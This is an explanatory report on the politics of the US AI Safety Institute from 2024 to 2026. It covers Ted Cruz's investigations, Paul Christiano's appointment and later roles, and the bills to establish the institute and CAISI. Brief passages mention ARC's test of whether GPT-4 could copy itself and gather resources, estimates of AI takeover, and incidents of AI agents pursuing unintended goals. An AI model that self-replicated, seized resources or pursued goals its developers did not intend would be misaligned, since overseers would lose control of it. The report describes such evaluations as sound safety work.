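Cruz took up the subject on July 1, 2024, in letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He cited White House figures showing that by April, agencies had completed every action the order required within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He asked "who performed the work" and suggested that it might have been IPA staff with outside pay. In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, his office left out the 180-day limit and wrote that agencies had completed "all required actions".

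No one could tell from the numbers whether IPA staff had done the work. Cruz himself noted in the letter to the Department of Transportation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees more to do. He asked for figures on new hires and reassigned employees, and for a list of everyone on an IPA assignment.

Cruz took his examples of outside influence from press reports. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used the program to fund associates in the White House science office, which was working on discrimination by algorithms. Moskovitz, whom Cruz called a leader of the EA movement, was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from inside the government to protect themselves from competition.

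That conclusion went well beyond the evidence. Schmidt and Moskovitz were individual donors, and the work they supported reflected different priorities. EA funders mostly worried about catastrophe, while the science office's work on discrimination was closer to what EA's critics on the left wanted. Moskovitz had a financial interest in AI through his Anthropic shares, but the order's reporting rule fell most directly on leading developers and spared most startups. Heavy rules can still favor large companies, as Greg Lukianoff had argued, but Cruz did not show that anyone had written this one for that purpose.

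In a footnote, Cruz also named Christiano as an official with ties to a dominant company and wrongly described him as the institute's head. The complaint had changed a great deal since the House letter, in which six members had asked NIST to fund better research. Cruz presented EA money as one part of a Biden program that also included censorship and favors for big companies.

The letters set a deadline of July 15, and Axios predicted a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They won, but no finding that an IPA fellow improperly influenced Biden's AI policy is publicly known. The assignments remained a normal way to hire specialists, and Buchanan pointed out that Trump has used them for AI experts too.

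### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Cruz wrote to RAND in September. On November 21, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The Centre is a British nonprofit that studies how governments should handle advanced AI. FARA requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organization or other "foreign principal" to register and disclose their activities and payments.

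Cruz documented a good deal of political activity by the Centre, which had commented on proposed federal AI policies, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington. It belonged to the institute's consortium, and NIST's draft guidance on misuse cited it several times. That same week it was co-hosting a San Francisco conference on AI safety with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The Centre's leaders lived in Britain, and Cruz described its US branch as a shell with a "virtual office".

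This was enough to make registration a fair question, since a foreign principal need not be a government. But a foreign organization is not a foreign agent just because it has opinions about US policy. An agent has to act for a foreign principal, for example at its request, under its direction or with its financing. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz showed that the Centre collaborated on research with the British institute, but not that the British government directed or paid for the Centre's work in Washington. He could have argued that the Centre was the principal and its American branch the agent, but he did not set out that relationship clearly. He did argue that the Centre lost the law's exemption for academic work by advocating policies.

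Cruz's letter did not mention effective altruism, but it shows how Republicans were coming to use the word "safety". He wrote that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. He said that people who believed in AI "safety" risks defined them as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, and he warned that European rules would bring censorship. Yet the conference he objected to concerned "severe risks" from the most advanced models. He also called Britain's institute a "regulator", although, like its American counterpart, it tested models and had no power to regulate them.

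The Centre said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately comment, and no enforcement action against the Centre is publicly known. In February 2025 Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a case against a policy nonprofit unlikely.

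### The left's objections and the defense

Critics on the left had raised some of these concerns before Cruz did. In April 2022, Winters (2022), who worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was indirectly paying White House science staff while holding large investments in AI companies. The critics in Politico's October 2023 article feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would immediately constrain technology companies. On this view, talk of extinction helped the companies because it made their products sound powerful and postponed questions about discrimination, privacy and working conditions.

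Some academics also objected to the philosophy. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that longtermism and related movements had intellectual roots in twentieth-century eugenics. That history may be a reason to examine the movement's values, but it isn't evidence of whether an AI model could help a terrorist make a virus.

The funders can be accused of neglecting present harms more fairly than the government as a whole can. Open Philanthropy put its AI grants under "potential risks from advanced AI", although its fellowship included people who worked on fairness. Biden's order covered discrimination at length. The institute's tests were narrower, and in December 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel that advised the president, urged a broader approach. In its *Recommendation* (2023) on setting up the institute, the committee wanted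 the country to lead in measuring AI's effects on people and society, with attention to "underrepresented and historically marginalized communities".

Defenders of the network replied that government needed technical skills that few other people had. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* presents Horizon as a way to close this gap. Washington had long accepted similar help from groups such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies since the 1970s.

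This is a good argument for hiring some of these people, because hardly anyone had tested advanced models for dangerous abilities before 2023, but it is less convincing as an argument for hiring mainly from one community. Universities, national laboratories and security companies also had people who knew how to design a sound test. If a few groups fund, train and review most of a field's experts, the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, which is what the House members meant by "self-referential".

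The defenders were mostly right that the funding was public, since anyone could look up the grants to RAND. The gaps in disclosure were in the government's records of Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments and in gifts that passed through intermediaries. In 2025, Moskovitz dealt with one conflict of interest by moving his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner.

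Their strongest reply was that much of the work concerned security. RAND used some of the money for research on biosecurity and China, which many Republicans cared about. But Republicans who distrusted the donors had little reason to credit the work for that. The left wanted the institute to follow NAIAC's advice and study harm to marginalized communities. That would not have won these Republicans over either, because it would have given Cruz a better example of "woke AI" than any he had found.

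## The 2024 objections to Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 the dispute over effective altruism spread to hiring at the AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign because they expected Paul Christiano to get a senior job there. The reported complaints were mostly professional, about how NIST hires people and what it can measure. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him anyway on April 16, as head of AI safety under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly. By July, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee were citing the appointment to support a charge of "government-Big Tech collusion".

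### How good the evidence of a revolt was

VentureBeat attributed the threats to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who asked not to be named. One said that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. VentureBeat also wrote that the choice "was said to come directly from" Raimondo, without identifying a source. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but published before hearing from any of them.

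Anonymous sources are normal in a story like this, since a government scientist who criticizes a cabinet secretary's choice takes a risk. But VentureBeat did not say whether its sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. One skeptical reader in the EA community suspected that the sources were outsiders, because a reporter quoting two NIST employees, even anonymously, would normally say so. Another replied that the sources might have wanted to hide where they worked. This reader thought the story was more likely than not to be broadly right, but conceded that it would be misleading if only one or two people had threatened to leave.

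No other outlet is known to have confirmed the threats. After the appointment, Ars Technica called VentureBeat's report "controversial" and treated the staff opposition as a rumor. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, and Ars Technica found no NIST employee who had publicly talked of leaving. No resignation over Christiano has become public since.

A few people at or near NIST were probably unhappy enough about the appointment to talk to a reporter. The evidence doesn't support much more than that, and certainly not a general revolt by NIST's scientists.

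### Christiano's career

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he led alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second one scores highly.

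Christiano led an early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognize but hard to define in code. Companies later used RLHF to turn raw language models into chatbots that follow instructions, so Christiano had helped make commercial AI products work, whatever his views on extinction.

Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research. Its testing project, ARC Evals, later became METR. METR's profile page *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former adviser and board member with no current connection to the group.

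Christiano had also been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust selects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. He stepped down in April 2024 to join the government, which removed an obvious conflict of interest because the institute wanted to test models from Anthropic and other companies.

### What he had said about catastrophe

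The public knew Christiano better for his estimates of the chance of an AI disaster. On the podcast Bankless in 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills people at around 10–20%, and said the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level might be closer to 50-50. The news coverage repeated the second number, with Ars Technica introducing him as someone known for predicting "a 50 percent chance AI development could end in 'doom'".

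He had tried to clear this up in a blog post that year, which gave separate estimates for separate outcomes:

- **"Probability of an AI takeover: 22%".** He gave 15% to a takeover by systems that humans build, and 7% to a later one by systems that AI builds.
- **Most humans die within ten years of "building powerful AI": 20%.** By powerful he meant able to make human labor obsolete. A takeover causes the deaths in a little over half of these cases (11%).
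- **Humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years: 46%.**

These outcomes overlap, so the percentages can't meaningfully be added together. The 46% estimate is the closest to the 50-50 from the podcast, and it covers much more than AI killing people. It includes futures in which AI systems run the world and most people survive, and futures in which AI speeds up technological change so much that something else destroys civilization.

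Christiano wrote that the numbers were meant "to quantify and communicate what I believe" and did not come from a calibrated model. He advised readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. He added that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and that he didn't recommend deferring even to that figure.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano argued with someone who thought disaster was at least 95% likely unless society changed radically. He said that he was "so far unpersuaded by arguments that takeover is a very strong default". He would put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if no one tried to prevent it. "Doomer", the usual label for people with high estimates, fits him loosely at best, because he was much more worried than most Americans but much less certain than people who think advanced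 AI will almost inevitably kill everyone.

### The complaint about a rushed hire

VentureBeat described Christiano's position as "crucial, though non-political". Cabinet secretaries choose their own political appointees, but a career post at a scientific agency should go to the best-qualified candidate through the agency's own procedures. If Raimondo chose someone for such a post and had her department rush the paperwork, NIST's scientists had a reasonable complaint unrelated to AI.

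There is little public evidence that Raimondo overrode anyone to appoint Christiano. She announced his appointment and four others herself, so she clearly supported him, but cabinet secretaries often announce their agencies' senior hires.

Biden's AI order also gave NIST an ordinary reason to hurry. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write its guidelines on testing, and the institute had only just gained a director. Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote on X that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon", since the order's "aggressive timelines require that to happen".

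NIST had made suspicion of the appointment more likely, though. Three months earlier, House members of both parties had complained about how it planned to choose its research partners, including a possible grant to RAND. VentureBeat connected that complaint to Christiano's appointment. The institute was already under criticism for secrecy, so it would have done well to explain how it picked the person in charge of its tests.

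### The complaint about speculative risk

NIST lists "measurement science" and "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies. A measurement is traceable if a chain of comparisons, each with a known margin of error, connects it to an agreed standard. A grocer's scale, for example, can be traced to the definition of the kilogram. Nothing comparable exists for the risk of an AI takeover. A scientist who had spent a career on traceable measurements might well be uncomfortable with a new colleague who had published a 22% estimate of that risk and called it a guess.

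Kaushik supported Christiano but took the reported threats to resign seriously. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work that the order assigned to the institute on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. He also said that NIST was "in uncharted territory" in trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models", and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive. He hoped the institute would build on NIST's strengths and not remake its mission. If the appointment would drive out NIST's "superstar scientists", he thought Raimondo should weigh that loss and reconsider. He later told his followers that the threats would be serious "if true".

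Ars Technica quoted less sympathetic critics. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, blamed Biden's order more than Christiano, because the order had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios". She argued that the real danger was what people do with technology, "not what technology autonomously does". Timnit Gebru mocked the blog post and said that Christiano had made up his numbers, which he had more or less acknowledged himself.

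Bender's objection would have applied to anyone who took the job. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a person can measure some of the abilities a takeover would require without having any opinion on how likely one is. In 2023, ARC tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money and other resources. The models were "ineffective" at this. The experiment was rough by NIST's standards, but other researchers could check the result, which happened to be reassuring.

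The Department of Commerce said that Christiano would design and run tests for "capabilities of national security concern", give guidance on such tests, and advise on reducing the risks. His estimates of AI risk could influence which hacking challenges the institute set, but not whether a model found the hidden string in one. Critics on the left feared that catastrophic risk would crowd out work on bias, and they were right about the tests the institute published in 2024.

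His views on policy were also more moderate than the label suggested. In October 2023 he had written in favor of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if its models reach particular levels of ability. He thought good ones could "dramatically reduce risk" but would not be enough without regulation. He did not think a pause in AI development was necessary yet, and wrote that companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan "for detecting and reacting to increasing risk". The institute hired him to detect such risk.

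Christiano has become more alarmed since. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) also summarizes his argument that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

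These numbers are still personal judgments, as Christiano said again in 2026. But the subject looks less speculative than it did when NIST's scientists reportedly objected to it. In 2024 he had little evidence of the kind he could cite by 2026, such as OpenAI's own prediction that AI might be able to take over all of AI research within 18 months, and public incidents in which AI agents had pursued goals their developers did not intend.

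### The complaint about effective altruism

Christiano had publicly documented connections to EA. His EA Forum profile describes him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which had given grants to ARC, and as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied catastrophic risks.

VentureBeat explained poorly why this mattered. It wrote that "many say" EA had become a "cult-like group", and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, whom a jury had convicted of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on whether Christiano could run a fair test.

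A stronger objection is that someone from a community that expects AI to be dangerous will tend to find danger. What the institute published while Christiano was responsible for its tests offers a rough check. The October 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is some evidence against the objection, since it was not alarmist about the model's abilities and the evaluators were frank about the limits of their tests.

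He was also only one of seven people on the leadership team. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on its AI risk framework. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had run research programs for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was there to bring in the views of outside groups. But Christiano's job mattered most for the tests, so having colleagues with other backgrounds only partly addresses the complaint. Published methods and outside review address it better, because they let skeptics find any bias.

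### The Senate Republican memo

On July 11, 2024, the conservative news site Breitbart published a memo from the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Ten days earlier, Ted Cruz had sent his letters about staff with outside pay, and the committee was about to vote on a bill to give the institute a legal basis. VentureBeat had described the dispute over Christiano's appointment as a quarrel inside a scientific agency, but the memo presented the appointment as an example of "government-Big Tech collusion" and the institute's alignment work as a route to censorship.

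Part of this inference is sound. A developer can use alignment methods to pursue political aims as effectively as any other aims. In RLHF, for example, if the people who compare answers dislike conservative arguments, the model will learn to make those arguments badly or avoid them, even without an explicit rule. Google's Gemini had shown five months earlier what tuning could do to a model's output. A conservative who learned that the government had hired a pioneer of RLHF had good reason to ask what he would be doing there.

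Alignment would lead to censorship only if officials chose what a model should say, did so on political grounds, and had some way to make companies comply. The argument fails because Christiano's job was to test models that other people had trained, and the institute could not order a company to retrain a model. Most of those tests measured what a model could do, rather than whether it was aligned or how it talked about Republicans.

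Christiano's advice on reducing risks came closer to the staff's concern. A developer that follows such advice may train its model to refuse certain questions about viruses or explosives, which limits what users can learn. If the institute had extended such advice to elections or vaccines, the charge would have had some basis. But the misuse guidance it published later that month dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms, and companies were free to ignore it.

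The charge of "collusion" had even less support. Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier, and the institute did not sign its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, until seven weeks after Breitbart published the memo. People who move between an industry and the office that examines it can have conflicts of interest, and Congress could reasonably have asked Christiano about his finances and recusals without invoking a theory about censorship.

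The memo also nearly reversed the original complaint. According to VentureBeat, critics of EA feared that people like Christiano would neglect "bias, misinformation" and other present-day problems to focus on the risk of extinction. The Republican staff instead associated him with an effort to police misinformation. Cruz made a similar charge against the people who had shaped the administration's AI rules in the RAND letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published that September. Whether or not the charge was true of others, Christiano had worked on machine learning theory and at OpenAI and ARC, and none of that work involved moderating social media posts.

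According to Breitbart, the memo also said that Christiano headed the whole institute, a mistake Cruz had also made in a footnote to his July 1 letters. Kelly was the director. NIST's staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, and Christiano's own website both gave his title as head of AI safety. "Head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute" is easy to misread, and even Patel, a friendly interviewer, introduced him as head of the institute as late as November 2026. The mistake helped the staff's case because it made the office look like the project of one man from OpenAI with frightening views. Kelly would have been a better target for anyone who wanted to show political control, because she had come straight from the White House, where she worked on Biden's order.

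### Christiano under Trump

Christiano kept his job despite the reported staff threats and the memo, and he stayed on when Trump took office and when the institute became CAISI in June 2025. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, described his government service as "spanning two administrations". Collin Burns, by contrast, lasted only days as the center's director in April 2026.

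By September 2026 Christiano had stopped running the tests and become a senior technical adviser to the center, though the exact date of the change is not publicly known. He also returned to ARC as executive director. He said he wanted to look for explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior and use them to detect and correct misalignment, while still spending some time advising governments. There is no public sign that anyone forced him out.

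That month Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is a non-voting observer at the company. He wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

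The appointment gave critics of the revolving door a much stronger example than they had in 2024, because an adviser to the government's testing center now helped oversee OpenAI, whose models the center tested. Christiano agreed to recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything else at the center that concerned OpenAI. This addresses the conflict of interest, but the center can no longer use him for the work it hired him to do.

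## The institute as a Biden program, and the attempts to write it into law

Republican staff wrote their memo about Paul Christiano as the Senate Commerce Committee prepared to vote on a bill to establish the institute in law. The law would have made the institute harder for the next president to rename or close. The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, but Ted Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans kept it out of the year's last must-pass legislation. In June 2026, a Republican-led House committee unanimously approved a similar bill that did not contain the word "safety".

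### An office tied to one president

NIST's framework for managing AI risk rests on a law that Congress passed in 2020, when Trump was president. The institute had no such law behind it. Commerce had announced that it was creating the institute at Biden's direction, and many of the institute's early tasks came from Biden's executive order on AI. A politician who attacked the order could therefore put the institute at risk without having any opinion about model testing.

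Vice President Kamala Harris strengthened the association by promoting the institute in a London speech on the day Commerce announced it and by representing the administration at the Bletchley summit. Her role became more important in July 2024, when Biden withdrew from the presidential race and she became the likely Democratic nominee. The Washington Examiner expected her to face the same criticism over technology policy as Biden had. Less than two weeks after Biden withdrew, Cruz told his committee that Harris had led the administration's executive actions on AI.

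Trump had been promising to cancel the order since December 2023. At a rally in Iowa that month, he said he would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day back in office, according to The Washington Times (2024).

The Republican Party (2024) promised in its July 8 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". It said Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

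This two-sentence passage sits between promises about cryptocurrency and space. It does not mention the institute or specify which ideas were left-wing. The order's commitment to equity was an obvious candidate, but the promise to repeal the whole order also covered its provisions on biological weapons, which were not obviously left-wing. The position probably did the party little harm, since AI was not yet a top concern for voters, as Fortune (2024) noted that month.

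Some conservatives objected more to Biden's method. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform's language an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to act alone. He said the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree", as quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. This is a fair criticism of the reporting requirement, which Biden created without a new law. But it is also an argument for letting Congress decide what the institute should do, as a bipartisan group of senators had already proposed.

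### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. Its sponsors came to include four Republicans: Todd Young of Indiana, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

The Republican sponsors described it as a bill about American leadership. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Blackburn praised the bill's research programs at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, in her state. She also said the bill would identify regulatory barriers to innovation and help the government use AI to detect fentanyl and improve border security. Young said it would establish voluntary standards "while accounting for potential risks".

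The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), in the version the committee approved, would have given NIST 90 days to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The institute would have assessed AI systems using information that was public or that companies volunteered, supported adversarial testing, and developed ways to detect and label synthetic content. The bill gave it no new enforcement authority. Companies could keep what they shared confidential, and organizations under the control of China or certain other foreign governments could not use the institute's resources.

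By then the bill's language had already become less open to attack. The April version assigned the institute research on "system and model safety" and guidelines for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI. The approved version dropped the first phrase and changed the second to "reliable and secure development, deployment, and use". It also dropped guidelines to keep AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". It is not publicly clear who asked for these changes, and committees rewrite bills for many reasons. But the changes suggest that the bill's supporters were becoming careful with the word "safety" months before Trump won, even though they kept it in the institute's name.

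### The markup of July 31, 2024

A markup is a meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on them. The committee had postponed this one several times, and Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, according to Axios. One would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order, those in the White House's earlier "AI Bill of Rights", and anything similar. Congress would also have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

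Axios (2024) later reported that Cruz's replacement had no co-sponsors and that no other senator supported it. In July 2024, even the other Republicans on his committee were not ready to back it.

Cruz gave his reasons in an opening statement, which his office released in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs" exaggerated the danger of their own products, and that the existential dangers were "all theoretical". He said their companies placed former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write rules for using AI responsibly, and applauded when the government created a new bureaucracy. He argued that the rules would protect big companies from competition and drive innovation to China. Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture", meaning that an industry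 gains control of its regulator.

He said the companies wanted a bureaucracy to stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change", and even annihilating the human race. This combined nearly every complaint that critics had made about AI safety. Different people worried about these things, often for conflicting reasons. The institute's duties under the bill did not include bias or climate change.

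The charge of regulatory capture had some basis. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week. Courts, insurers and government buyers can also come to expect companies to follow voluntary guidance, which is easier for a large company than for a startup. But the bill did not let the institute license anyone or keep a competitor's model off the market. Cruz seems to have been more worried about what would follow the bill, since he described the markup as the "first steps" toward heavy European-style regulation.

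He preferred "incremental and targeted" laws, such as his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people. He also accepted that Congress could already guard against some AI risks, citing "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as an example. Three months later, the institute published tests of how well a model could exploit such vulnerabilities.

### The equity amendment

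Cruz had more success with narrower amendments. The committee adopted several, including one on equity that passed by voice vote. That amendment required the president to issue a directive within seven days of the bill becoming law. Under the directive, federal agencies could not "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 ideas.

The first nine ideas are not about AI. One is that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist", and another is that a hard work ethic is. The nine closely follow a list of "divisive concepts" in an order on federal diversity training that Trump signed in 2020. The last four do concern AI:

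- Developers should design AI systems in an "equitable way" to avoid disparate impacts on legally protected or other groups.
- Developers should modify input data for the same purpose.
- Developers should conduct "disparate impact or equity impact assessments" before they deploy a system.
- Agencies should review input data to ensure that a system fits their view of "bias or misinformation" and "contains no positions contrary to the position of the Federal Government".

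A disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more than another, regardless of intent. For example, hiring software that rejects people with gaps in their employment might screen out more women than men. Many conservatives think efforts to prevent such results push employers toward quotas. But federal law lets workers sue over some disparate impacts in hiring. The amendment would have stopped NIST from even recommending a check that could help an employer avoid such a lawsuit.

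The last item is easier to defend, because few people of any party would want agencies to vet training data for agreement with the government. The ban would also have applied to a later administration that wanted to vet the data for "woke" ideas.

The approved bill also dealt with Cruz's complaint about staff paid from outside the government. Before an outside fellow or consultant did any AI work under the act, that person and the agency's head would have to certify that the work included no "inherently governmental functions". Inspectors general would report every year on how many such people each agency used, what they did and who paid them. The provision was sensible, because Congress lacked much of this information.

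The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A voice vote does not record who was opposed, so it is not evidence that Cruz had changed his mind. Another AI bill that day, on shared computing resources for researchers, passed 19–7 in a roll call vote.

Cantwell answered the charge of regulation by arguing that companies could ignore the institute. In the statement that Blackburn's office published after the vote, Cantwell described the institute as "already developing voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced AI models and systems". She did not mention the equity amendment there. Democrats had a majority on the committee and could have asked for a recorded vote on the amendment. They may have accepted it to keep Republican support, or expected to remove it later.

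### Why the bill failed

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, whose title omitted the word "safety". By October the House Science Committee had approved it, and supporters wanted the two chambers to agree on a final text.

On October 21 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 60 signatories. ITI and ARI (2024) asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year that would authorize the institute and fund it to do research and test models before release, but did not ask it to make testing compulsory. They warned that without such an institute the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules".

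The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support openly available models, also signed. They had little to gain from rules that favored a few closed developers, so their signatures weaken the case a critic could make that large companies wanted the institute for their own purposes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

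With so little time left, the bill needed to be attached to legislation that had to pass. The annual defense bill was the last bill likely to include AI measures, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), but negotiators left many of them out. Congress passed the defense bill on December 18. Its AI provisions mostly concerned the military's use of the technology, and Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) noted that they were the first this Congress had passed and probably the last. Also on December 18, Cantwell formally reported the institute's bill to the full Senate, which took no further action on it.

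Axios attributed the exclusion of the institute's bill and several other AI measures to a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party. Republicans also had an ordinary political reason to wait, because in January they would control the Senate and Cruz would chair the committee.

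Still, Cruz explained his opposition by where the bills came from, telling Axios that he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's and Democrats' approach to regulation. By then the institute's bill ruled out new enforcement powers and included his language on equity, so he had already won many of the changes that a critic of its content might want. This is some of the best evidence that the institute's association with Biden kept it from being written into law, although Cruz also disagreed on policy, fearing that a voluntary office would lead to regulation.

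Young, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said he would reintroduce it and was "happy to call it something else", which shows that he thought the name might be part of the problem. He also said that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the bill, although Cruz had argued at length that it would help big companies and slow down small ones.

The bill would have put the institute's name and duties into federal law, so the Commerce Department could not have changed them without Congress. Because it did not pass, they depended largely on what the next secretary of commerce wanted.

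### Obernolte's 2026 bill

Obernolte tried again under Trump, after Commerce renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that his plan to make it permanent built on recommendations from the bipartisan House task force he co-led in the previous Congress. He also included the idea in a broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

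The separate bill on the center, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, reached the House on June 18, 2026. Its first co-sponsors were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House Science Committee.

Obernolte then revised it in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). NIST would house a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", keeping the initials CAISI. Companies outside adversary countries could sign voluntary agreements to have the center evaluate their models, in classified settings if necessary, for risks involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The center would also assess models from foreign adversaries and compare their abilities with those of American models.

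The limits on the center's power are stricter than in 2024. The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. No federal, state or local government could regulate a company's related activities using what the company gave the center. The center's legal basis would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The following comparison shows how the language changed. The middle column is the text that the Senate committee approved in July 2024.

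| | Senate bill, April 2024 | Senate bill, as approved | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| **Goal for AI systems** | "safe" development and use | "reliable and secure" development and use | "security and reliability" |
| **Rights and equity** | Guidelines to protect privacy and other rights | Ban on federal equity policies for AI | Neither |
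| **Labeling synthetic content** | Included | Included | Not included |

By 2026 the politically safest way to describe the center's work was as security against foreign adversaries and attackers. Obernolte's substitute does not use the word "safety", and it avoids the fight over equity by neither promoting nor banning it. The committee still wanted NIST to work on synthetic content but put that work in a separate bill, which kept the center away from the subject that had most resembled content moderation.

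The technical work changed much less. Testing models for cyberattack skills and help with weapons had been central to the institute under Biden. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members at the 2026 markup agreed by voice vote to two Democratic amendments, which added research on explaining how models work and assessments of AI that does AI research on its own. People worried about losing control of AI had long wanted this work. Foushee withdrew another amendment, which would have added assessments of child safety.

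The committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25. Babin presented it as support for Trump's AI Action Plan, especially its goal of protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Republicans who voted for it were making their own president's center permanent, so Cruz's 2024 objection no longer applied. But the vote does not show that many of them had changed their minds, because the same committee had approved Obernolte's bill under Biden.

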